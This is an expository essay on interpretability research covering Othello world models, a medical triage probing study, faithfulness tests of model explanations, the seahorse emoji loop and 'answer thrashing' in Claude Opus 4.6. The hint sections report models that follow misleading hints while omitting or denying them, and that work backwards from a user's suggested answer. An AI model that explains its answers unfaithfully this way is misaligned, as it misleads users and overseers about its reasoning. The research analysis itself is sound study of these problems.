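The best evidence that a model can build a world model from sequences alone comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't state the colour of each disc, so a model that uses the colours to find legal moves has to work them out.

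Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained one transformer on about 112,000 championship Othello games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The models received only the moves, with no board or rules. Memorisation can't explain how the models choose legal moves, because a model trained on games that used just three of the four possible opening moves still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

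The researchers first tried a linear probe that labelled each square black, white or empty. On the synthetic model, it was wrong for at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. A more flexible, nonlinear probe was wrong for only 1.7%, so they concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the first probe had failed because it was trained to detect the wrong variable, disc colour. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe for these categories was right for up to 99.6% of squares. The player about to move alternates between black and white, so working out a disc's colour means combining its owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe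 can't do.

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised moves for these boards, so this is strong evidence that it computes its moves from the board. Nanda and colleagues did about as well by adding a single vector for the changed disc at each layer.

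*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, also learned the board layout.

The championship model looks quite different. The first two rows of the table come from Li and colleagues, and the rest from Vafa and colleagues, who tested the same two models.

| | Championship model | Synthetic model |
|---|---|---|
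| Illegal first choices | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by the best nonlinear probe | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Valid games without detours | 100% | 100% |
| Valid games with 1% random detours | 66% | 99% |
| Valid games with 10% random detours | 5% | 97% |
| Same continuations accepted for the same board | 0% | 98% |

A probe can therefore decode the board from a model whose behaviour is brittle. An error rate of 9.4% means the probe gets about six squares wrong per board, and one wrong disc can make an illegal move look legal. Some of those errors may be the probe's own, but even small inaccuracies in the model's board can make it play badly in unfamiliar positions.

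The synthetic model's success under detours is less surprising than it appears, because the model was trained on random legal moves. A random legal detour is ordinary input for it, as it is for the random-walk taxi model. The edits to unreachable boards are better evidence that the synthetic model's method works outside the training data. Vafa and colleagues conclude that models learn more of the true structure from random data than from real-world data. But in both domains, the model trained on random sequences also had far more training data, so these comparisons don't show how much the randomness helped.

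### A board computed by local rules

The synthetic model seems to compute its accurate board from many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a neuron in the second layer that responds when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron pushes the model towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Neurons in later layers respond to patterns that make a particular move legal, and interventions confirmed that the model uses these neurons to choose moves.

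The A4 rule is right when the new disc traps B4 and C4. But a disc on A4 may instead trap discs along a diagonal and leave that row unchanged, and then other rules have to correct the mistake. If the corrections work in most positions, a probe will read the board accurately and edits to the board will change the moves as expected. An unusual game could make several rules go wrong at once. This would explain the championship model's collapse, although the evidence for these rules comes from the synthetic model.

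The model may not always need the whole board either. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which they could read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the logit lens gave the right legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and more often towards the end. Fewer squares are empty by then, so the model may use a shortcut. Yet editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed its predicted moves, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so the model appears to use the shortcut alongside the board.

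### Failures on new tasks

In a later test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained existing models on small amounts of data for new tasks. A small dataset leaves many ways to generalise, and the researchers reasoned that a model with a world model should generalise according to it. For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model on a few labelled games, and collected its predicted labels $\hat{y}$ for other games. After repeating this with many sets of labels, they calculated

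$$R = P(\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j \mid \text{same board}), \qquad D = P(\hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}_j \mid \text{different boards}).$$

The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on $R$ and 0.62 on $D$, while one with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both.

This result is consistent with the editing experiments, because a model can use the board to choose moves without relying on it to learn a new task. Its activations also contain other information that can differ between two games that reach the same board, such as which discs the last move flipped. The model may have used such details to learn the new task.

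The same paper describes a transformer that predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. The researchers trained it further to predict gravitational force, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Instead, the search returned a different, strange formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search found Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

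This control shows that the search can find the right law, so the model's force predictions were poor. But such a search returns some formula for almost any set of predictions. The strange formulas summarise the model's errors, and there's no evidence that the model contains them.

In reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure partly to the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training the model treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. The reply identifies three missing inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and tries to supply them. It also reports that transformers with a long context learn a model like Kepler's, based on the geometry of the whole orbit, while those with a short context learn one like Newton's, based on local forces.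 A model can predict positions from an ellipse without representing force, so failing a test on force doesn't show that it lacks a coherent account of orbits.

### Missed hazards in medical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) make almost the opposite claim about medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. In *Interpretability without actionability*, they argue that language models have the knowledge to recognise dangerous cases but often fail to act on it.

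The medical triage study used 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous and the other 256 harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general chatbot, flagged 65 of the hazardous cases (45%). Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, flagged 51 (35%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations scored 0.982 at ranking hazardous cases above harmless ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

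The researchers then tried four ways of changing the models' internal activity to correct the missed hazards. The Steerling results cover only the 132 hazards that a physician wrote for the study.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard-related concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
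| Activation patching, standard strength (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, five times stronger | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering towards detected cases, standard strength (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering towards detected cases, ten times stronger | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the best result left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably turn a model's internal knowledge into correct answers. The results support this for the methods tested, but it's less clear that the models had the knowledge or that all the missed hazards were real errors.

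The researchers counted a hazard as detected only if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Because the prompt attributed the message to a care coordinator, Qwen often recommended contacting the patient's healthcare provider, which the list didn't cover. With a better list, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105, so about half of the original misses were probably adequate replies. The researchers say this doesn't bias the comparison of methods because they used the same list before and after each change. But a method that "corrected" an already adequate reply could only have changed its wording.

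The probe's score is also hard to interpret because most of the hazardous cases were written by a physician, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages. Labelling every physician-written case hazardous and every real message harmless would be right 80% of the time and score 0.83 on the same ranking scale. The probe was right 96% of the time, so it must have used more than the source of the message. But a probe on the earliest layer, where the model had done very little processing, already scored 0.96, possibly from words like "overdose" alone. The probe shows that Qwen's activations preserve the information needed to recognise a hazard, but not that Qwen had classified the case as dangerous and then failed to use that classification.

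The interventions don't settle the question either. When the researchers switched off random concepts in Steerling, it detected 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected. Its new answers had little relation to its old ones. The original answers involved random sampling, so simply answering again may have produced the changes.

Changing the autoencoder features had no effect at all, which is hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But changing random features had no effect either, and the autoencoder was weak. It was trained on only these 400 cases and used an average of 1,455 features at a time.

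The other two methods both add the average difference between detected and missed cases to Qwen's activations, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At standard strength, a random direction worked as well as steering. At five times that strength, steering corrected ten more hazards than it lost, while a random direction lost six more than it corrected, so the steering direction seems to matter. But the researchers calculated that direction from the same hazards they tested it on, and they don't report whether steering caused more false alarms on the harmless cases.

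They also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for a person to review. This could work whether or not Qwen uses the information, provided the probe does well on messages from a single source.

### Absent, unused or unreliable

An investigator who argues that information is absent has to look for it in the runs that fail. She also has to look for it in more than one form, because the first Othello probe missed a board representation that was there. If none of her probes does better than it would on an untrained network, absence becomes more plausible but isn't proven. She can disprove it by repairing the failure without supplying the supposedly missing information, as strengthening the heads did for parentheses.

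A model may not use the information a probe finds in it. An investigator can test this by editing the information and checking whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the editing method may be ineffective, so she needs a case where the same kind of edit does work. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a comparison of this kind, in which deeper Othello models use their representation of the board to choose moves but shallow ones don't. The triage study has no clear case of a successful edit, so its failed corrections can't show that Qwen had the knowledge but didn't use it.

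The remaining possibility is that the model uses the information but computes it by unreliable rules. The championship Othello model is a good candidate. To test this, an investigator could read the model's internal board just before it makes an illegal move. If that board is wrong and the move would be legal on it, the model probably used the board and the fault lies in the rules that computed it. To check for coincidence, she could count how often the same move would be legal on the model's incorrect boards from other games. She could then correct the wrong squares on the internal board, which should make the model choose a legal move.

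## Misleading hints and the explanations that omit them

A model can also fail by explaining its answer badly, and researchers can induce this failure with a misleading hint. They take a multiple-choice question that a model would normally answer with, say, (C), and add that an expert chose (B), a wrong answer. Many models switch to (B), then justify it with facts about the question without mentioning the expert.

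The experimenter knows that the hint caused the model to switch answers, because nothing else in the prompt changed. This does not show how the model produced its explanation.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they took questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and added biases, such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that the right answers followed a positional pattern. These biases shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations.

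Chen, Benton and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning increased a model's use of hints, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

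These rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% when Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. They also depend on how researchers count. Three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with the user, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

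### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

In the experiments above, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and may influence it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning or rewording it. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

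If a user asks for an explanation after the model has answered, that explanation can't have influenced the answer. The model might base it on whatever caused the answer, or only on the question and the answer.

Reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer even if it doesn't mention the hint. A hint for (B) might lead the model to write down only the facts that favour (B), and those facts might then lead it to (B). Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found evidence of this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and replaced all of it with three dots, which changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings. Another analysis found that part of the hint's influence passed through reasoning that never mentioned it.

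They also argue that many of these omissions make the reasoning incomplete rather than false. To test this, they sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses would reach about the same figure, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$, and a user normally sees only one response. For hints hidden in metadata or conveyed by black squares beside the answers, sampling more responses raised the chance little.

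### Why transcripts can't settle the question

When a model's explanation omits the hint, people often conclude that the model invented the explanation without access to the real cause of its answer. On this view, the model looks at the question and the answer (B) and writes a plausible defence of (B), as it might if someone else had chosen the answer.

The rival view is that the hint affects the computation behind the explanation but doesn't appear in the explanation itself. For example, the hint might influence which facts the model cites. A model trained on human explanations might omit the hint because those explanations mostly cite facts about the question.

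An explanation that omits the hint is about equally likely under both views, and thousands more transcripts wouldn't change that. A mention of the hint wouldn't settle the matter either, because the hint is still in the prompt when the model explains itself. The model could reread it and guess that it mattered, as anyone reading the prompt could. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that claimed to see no hint in a question while following one. Even a false denial like this could come from a model that invents its explanations or from one that uses the hint without naming it.

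*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the more general objection that existing tests of explanations measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends checking written reasoning with interventions such as activation patching.

Probes that Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained on a model's activations could predict, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would argue its way to the hinted answer. The relevant information is therefore present that early, but as with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it writes the explanation.

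### Testing for the hint inside the model

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked for causal evidence, using explanations requested after the answer. The experiment used 2,116 questions from BIG-Bench Hard and put the same sentence before each one: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." The expert's choice X was always a wrong option. The effect of the hint is

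$$P(\text{answer} = X \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{answer} = X \mid \text{no hint}).$$

The subtraction matters because the three main models chose X about 22% of the time without any hint. The prompt for the explanation was "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and the model continued it for up to 48 tokens.

| Model | Increase in answers naming X (percentage points) | Explanations citing the hint |
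|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.37% |

To check the counts, Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that the automatic search had flagged and looked through the rest for mentions it had missed. There were only eight among 8,464 explanations. In seven of the eight, the 48-token limit had cut the explanation off just before it named the expert, so longer explanations might cite the hint more often.

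The experiment tested whether the hint influenced the explanation by keeping the answer fixed at X and changing the hint to name a different wrong option, X′. In an early test, this swap slightly changed the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation. The hint therefore has some effect on the explanation, though the model may only have reacted to the disagreement between the expert and the answer. It is harder to tell whether the explanation uses the internal state that the hint produced when the model chose its answer.

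Eftekharizadeh tried three measures of this, each with its own matched null. The simplest, component attribution, tests whether a few attention heads and MLPs account for most of the hint's effect on the explanation. The null is a random set of components of the same kinds from the same layers. On one group of questions, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as the random set. On another group, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.

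The measure is also sensitive to how much of the text is scored. In an earlier experiment with a different hint, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as a random set. When the researcher scored the whole text instead of a single position, the ratio fell to 1.28. The failure on explanations may therefore be due as much to weak measurement as to the absence of a mechanism.

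The transport test copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. This moved the first-word probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of swapping the hint itself. Activations from a run with the hint for X′ moved them almost as much, by 0.189, so the shift isn't evidence that the explanation used what was copied. Some of the activations had landed at the wrong positions in the text, where they disturbed the model whichever option the hint named.

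After a correction that kept the texts the same length, the difference between the two hints was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. This makes a large effect unlikely, but the result comes from only 40 questions in one model. The paper also claims that the copied activations still had a clear general effect, but the interval for that effect in its appendix includes zero.

### The scrambled labels

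The main test looked for directions in the residual stream that represent which option the hint names. It assumes that the model's state on question $i$, when the hint names option $c$, is

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic},$$

where $\alpha_i$ depends on the question, $\beta_c$ depends on the hinted option, and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is noise. Subtracting two runs on the same question removes $\alpha_i$ and leaves approximately $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$, which gives a direction for that pair of options.

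Eftekharizadeh fitted these directions on four-fifths of the questions and tested them on the rest. They predicted the differences between runs with an R² above 0.93 in every model, where 1 is perfect. Eftekharizadeh then edited the model's state at the last token before the answer, either erasing its component along the direction or replacing that component with its value under the other hint. The table shows how much each edit changed the explanation's first-word probabilities, as a percentage of the change from swapping the hint itself.

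| Model | R² | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.938 | 0.00% | −0.02% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.955 | 0.28% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.972 | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.941 | −0.06% | 0.05% |

The strongest result is the 0.28% in Llama-3.2-3B. The hint direction clearly outperformed one null, a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the model's activations, in all three draws. From this comparison alone, a researcher could reasonably report that the explanation uses the model's representation of the hint.

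The stricter null shuffles the option labels separately for each question and then repeats the fitting procedure. Although the shuffled labels no longer match the hints, erasing the resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The edits were about the same size, so larger edits don't explain this. The result failed the test, which required the top of the confidence interval for the shuffled direction's share of the effect to be below half.

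This null may be too strict. Shuffling changes the labels but not the activations, so the scrambled direction is still a mixture of real differences between hints. Erasing it may remove some information about the hint, which would explain why erasing it had so much more effect than erasing the random direction. A defender of the rival view could argue that both edits removed parts of the same signal. It would help to add a null fitted to the differences between two wordings of a hint for the same option.

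The effects are also tiny. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edits had exactly zero effect on the written explanation in 1,987 of 2,010 comparisons. But each edit changed only one position in one early layer. The expert's sentence stayed in the prompt, where attention heads could still read it, so we should expect a small effect even if the explanation depends heavily on the hint. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the tests haven't established that the explanation uses the hint, which seems right.

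### One partial pass

The researcher tested Llama-3.2-1B after the other three models, and it met the criterion for the replacement edit. The scrambled direction reproduced 16% to 23% of the effect, and the random direction 1% to 4%.

The edits differed in size, which makes this pass hard to interpret. The hint direction changed the model's state about three times as much as the scrambled direction and twelve times as much as the random one. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled edit as large as the hint edit would have reproduced roughly 40% to 65% of the effect, and the result would probably fail the test.

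Swapping the hint also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain, so the edit may have carried this agreement rather than the identity of the hinted option. The model passed in all three random draws, but only the nulls differed between draws, so these aren't three independent confirmations. Erasing the direction also had an effect on an earlier set of questions in the same model, but that effect disappeared on the final set.

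This single-author preprint tested models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and used one wording of the hint in its main tests. The researcher did choose the main analysis and its thresholds before looking at the final test data, and reported the measures that failed, so selective reporting is less of a concern than usual.

### A suggested answer traced into the reasoning

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that a suggestion can shape a model's reasoning. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot Anthropic released to the public. They trained a substitute for its MLPs with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and then drew attribution graphs, which trace how active features affect one another and the output.

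In one prompt, the model had to work out cos(23423), which it can't do directly, and then multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the attribution graph, features for the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it.

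The researchers tested this by inhibiting the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" in the original model, which moved its response away from 0.8. They also changed the number the user suggested, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

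The changed suggestions matter because a model that was guessing well might also have written 0.8, since the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755. Such a model would be much less likely to reach whichever number the user suggested.

This case includes a proposed route from the hint to a particular step in the reasoning, which the hint experiments lack. It supports the view that a hint can act through reasoning that looks like an ordinary calculation. It doesn't conflict with Eftekharizadeh's results, because those concern explanations requested after the answer, and the reasoning here came before it.

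The evidence is also limited. Lindsey and colleagues traced one prompt of this kind and already had a clear guess about what they would find. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases for the paper. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to the suggestion.

Inhibiting features might also have disrupted the arithmetic in general. A more specific test would replace the features for "4" with those for "3" and leave the prompt unchanged. If the model divides the suggested answer by 5, it should then write 0.6. Repeating this over many prompts, alongside equally strong changes to unrelated features, would show how often the model works backward from the suggested answer.

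In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. When asked afterwards how it had done so, it said it had added the units, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph showed the model estimating the approximate size of the sum while separately looking up the last digit. Other researchers found similar heuristics in Llama 3 8B. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a different process.

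The explanation is wrong about the method, but the model may still have used something from the original calculation to produce it. The graph traces the answer, 95, and not the words of the explanation. Tracing "carried the 1" back through the model would be a better test of where the explanation came from.

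## Visible loops of self-correction: the seahorse emoji and answer thrashing

Sometimes a model writes a wrong answer, says that it is wrong, and then makes a similar mistake. These corrections are visible in the reply, but they aren't necessarily signs of an inner struggle. Chatbots asked for a seahorse emoji may print one wrong emoji after another. During training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went back and forth between two answers to a geometry problem. The two loops look alike, but their proposed causes are quite different.

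### The missing emoji

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each computer character, has no seahorse emoji, though many people are sure they remember one. In *Long time no sea*, Sephton (2026) found a seahorse among the built-in pictures of a 1988 Japanese word processor, but the well-known Japanese emoji sets of 1997 and 1999 don't contain one. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* says the 1988 picture is almost certainly not what people remember.

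Models make a similar mistake, then try to print the emoji. They often produce a horse, a tropical fish or a dolphin, identify it as wrong, and try again. In one long reply published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, the model writes "FINAL ANSWER" and keeps going. It also gives the beaver emoji's Unicode number as the seahorse's.

In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, Theia Vogel (2025) used the logit lens to look for the cause. As *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) describes the result, the late layers build a state that works like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No item in the vocabulary matches this state, so the unembedding step gives some other emoji the highest score.

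Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes an explanation by Brian Huang that spells out this last step. Each vocabulary item $t$ has its own vector $u_t$, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the final state $h$:

$$\text{logit}_t = h \cdot u_t.$$

In an invented example, the vectors have only three numbers, for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji". A request for a horse emoji produces the state (0, 1, 2), and a request for a seahorse emoji produces (1, 1, 2). The vocabulary has three items.

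| Item | Vector | Score and probability, horse request | Score and probability, seahorse request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 (67%) | 3 (42%) |
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 (24%) | 3 (42%) |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1 (9%) | 2 (16%) |

A seahorse emoji with the vector (1, 1, 1) would have the highest score, 4. Without it, the horse and fish emojis tie, and the model prints one of them.

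Spicker claims that the model produces the substitute with the same confidence as a real match. In this example it is less confident, giving the best item 42% for the seahorse and 67% for the horse. Real models might behave either way, and anyone with access to their output probabilities could check.

### What the logit lens can't show here

"Seahorse plus emoji" is Vogel's interpretation of the lens readings. The lens can only rank items in the model's vocabulary, which has no seahorse emoji, so it could not show one even if the model represented it perfectly. Vogel had to infer the combination from the items that do appear, and similar items might appear if the state represented "sea creature" and "horse" separately.

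Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a rival explanation along those lines from a writer named van der Meulen, who suggests that the model splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", ends up among the sea animals, and prints a tropical fish. This explanation is also untested, and both explanations predict a fish.

Saying that the vocabulary lacks a seahorse token is also a simplification. Computers store the horse face, tropical fish, dolphin and spiral shell emojis as four bytes each, and the first three bytes are the same for all four. Some tokenizers split emojis into pieces like these, so a model may already be limited to this group of animals before it chooses the last piece. It has a token for every piece, but no last piece completes a seahorse. Someone studying such a model would have to apply the lens at each piece and report where the failure happens.

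In a passage quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel offers a conjecture about why models expect the emoji to exist. They may have picked up the belief from the many people in their training data who hold it, or models and people may both assume it exists because Unicode has so many other sea animals. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

Spicker argues that the fault lies in the model's output vocabulary, and that more factual training wouldn't help because the model's knowledge of the world is already correct. This seems wrong, because whether Unicode contains a seahorse is a fact about the world, and a model that had learned it could answer "there isn't one" in ordinary words. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, all answered "No" when asked whether the emoji exists. At least one of them cited Emojipedia, so it may have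 looked the answer up. The models were only asked to vote, so we don't know what they would do if someone insisted that they print the emoji. The visible failure seems to need both a false belief that the emoji exists and the lack of an output for it.

### A causal test for the emoji

No one seems to have tested Vogel's account causally, but a fairly direct test is possible. A researcher could add an output vector for an imaginary seahorse emoji, built from the way other animals' names relate to their emojis. If the late state combines "seahorse" with "emoji", the model should choose the new item and stop correcting itself. As a matched control, the researcher could build a vector in the same way for another animal that has no emoji. If the model chose that one just as often, that would mean it chooses the new vectors whenever it is asked for a missing animal.

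The researcher could also edit the late state, replacing the part for "seahorse" with the part for "dolphin", and check whether the model outputs a dolphin emoji. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a similar test for a related failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer even though the right one can be decoded from its activations. The researchers edit the final state only at the first step of the answer. They count separately the cases where the edit recovers the right first token but the model may have completed a different name that starts with that token. The emoji test would need the same precaution, because emojis can share their first three bytes. A control keeps the experiment's restriction on the first token but omits the edit, which shows how much the restriction achieves alone.

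### Why the loop continues

The missing emoji explains the first mistake better than it explains the corrections. Once a model has printed a fish, it can detect the mismatch by reading its own reply. Van der Meulen suggests that training data contain many statements followed by a correction, so a correction becomes the most likely continuation. The next attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

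This account doesn't require an internal error signal before the model has written anything. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about inferring one. Researchers pushed models off topic by altering their activations, and the models sometimes stopped and restarted their answers. Across 146 such episodes, a group of sparse autoencoder features associated with self-correction was 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in baseline episodes without a correction. In a representative episode, the features' activity began to change before the correction appeared in words. Although this activity looks like that of an internal monitor, simply placing the off-topic text in the model's reply was also enough to trigger a restart. The researchers therefore say that the restarts don't require an explanation based on internal state.

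The same control would work well for emojis. If someone puts a horse emoji in a model's reply to a request for a dolphin emoji, the model should correct it once, print a dolphin and stop. If it does, the seahorse loop is probably ordinary correction, repeated because no attempt can succeed.

### Answer thrashing

The second loop comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a long document published with the model. During training, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It reached the equation

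$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12,$$

which gives $S = 24$, and it worked this out correctly several times. Yet it kept stating that the answer was 48. It wrote "AAGGH", suggested that a demon had possessed it, and declared that its fingers were possessed. In the end it derived 24 once more, then gave 48 as its final answer in the next line.

Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". The problem's answer label was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and had seen similar behaviour in the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic didn't see this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

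The model can't print a seahorse emoji because none exists, but here it could have written 24 at any point. So we can't tell from a loop of corrections alone whether the right output is unavailable, or is available but the model keeps producing a different one.

Readers of the transcript are also tempted to make three claims at once, though the evidence for each is very different. The claims are that two computations compete inside the model, that features for negative emotions are active, and that the model is distressed.

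### Do two computations compete?

The evidence for competition is fairly good, partly because some of it doesn't come from the transcript. Anthropic knew from its training records that the model had been rewarded for writing 48. The wrong label works like an accidentally planted behaviour, so we would expect the model to have learned a tendency to answer 48 even if it had never commented on it.

Anthropic also used an attribution graph to trace the answer "48" back to a feature it calls "say 48", which was already active while the model was processing the problem. It then used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, on a token from the problem statement. One description included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the model recalled 48 from the problem before doing any algebra.

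The oracle is weaker evidence than the graph because it can write descriptions that are plausible but wrong. The analysis also traces only one of the two competing answers. If a graph for the other answer, 24, led back to the algebra, it would show that the two answers come from different routes.

The system card also doesn't report the effect of inhibiting the "say 48" feature. If a memorised answer is competing with the algebra, inhibiting the feature should leave 24 as the final answer and end the thrashing. Inhibiting a feature for another number equally strongly should do neither. In the parentheses task, strengthening reliable attention heads corrected GPT-2 XL's errors, so researchers can test for competition between components by changing their relative strength.

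Even if the first 48 came from memory, the model may have copied the later ones. Attention heads that copy earlier text could make 48 more likely once it has appeared several times. To test this, someone could replace the earlier 48s in the transcript with 24s and let the model continue. If it went back to 48, memory would be the better explanation.

Anthropic says it "often" found thrashing where the label was wrong, but to assess that link we'd also need to know how often a wrong label leads to thrashing and how often thrashing happens with a correct one. If models also thrash regularly on hard problems with correct labels, a memorised answer can't be the whole explanation.

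The model's explanations in the transcript include accidents, its fingers and a demon, but never training. Like an explanation that omits a misleading hint, they are weak evidence of what caused the answer.

### Features labelled "panic" and "frustration"

Anthropic found several sparse autoencoder features that it describes as suggestive of internal representations of emotion. A feature for panic and anxiety was active on cases of answer thrashing. Another, for self-deprecating admissions of error, was active on many of these cases, and a feature related to frustration was active on some.

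To show what these features represent, Anthropic presents the dataset passages that activate each one most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. If the passages are mostly about people panicking, "panic" is a reasonable name, but it is based only on the strongest examples. The feature may behave differently at lower levels of activity, or it may also respond to something else those passages share, such as urgency.

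The other places where the features were active are informative. The panic feature was also active on many long stretches of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active, for reasons other than spurious ones, on about 0.5% of training episodes. The frustration feature was active when the model was stuck on an integral $I$. After several substitutions, the model arrived at

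$$I = \frac{\pi^2}{3} - 4\left(\frac{\pi^2}{12} - \frac{I}{4}\right),$$

which simplifies to $I = I$. It wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then called the symmetry of the integral "amazing".

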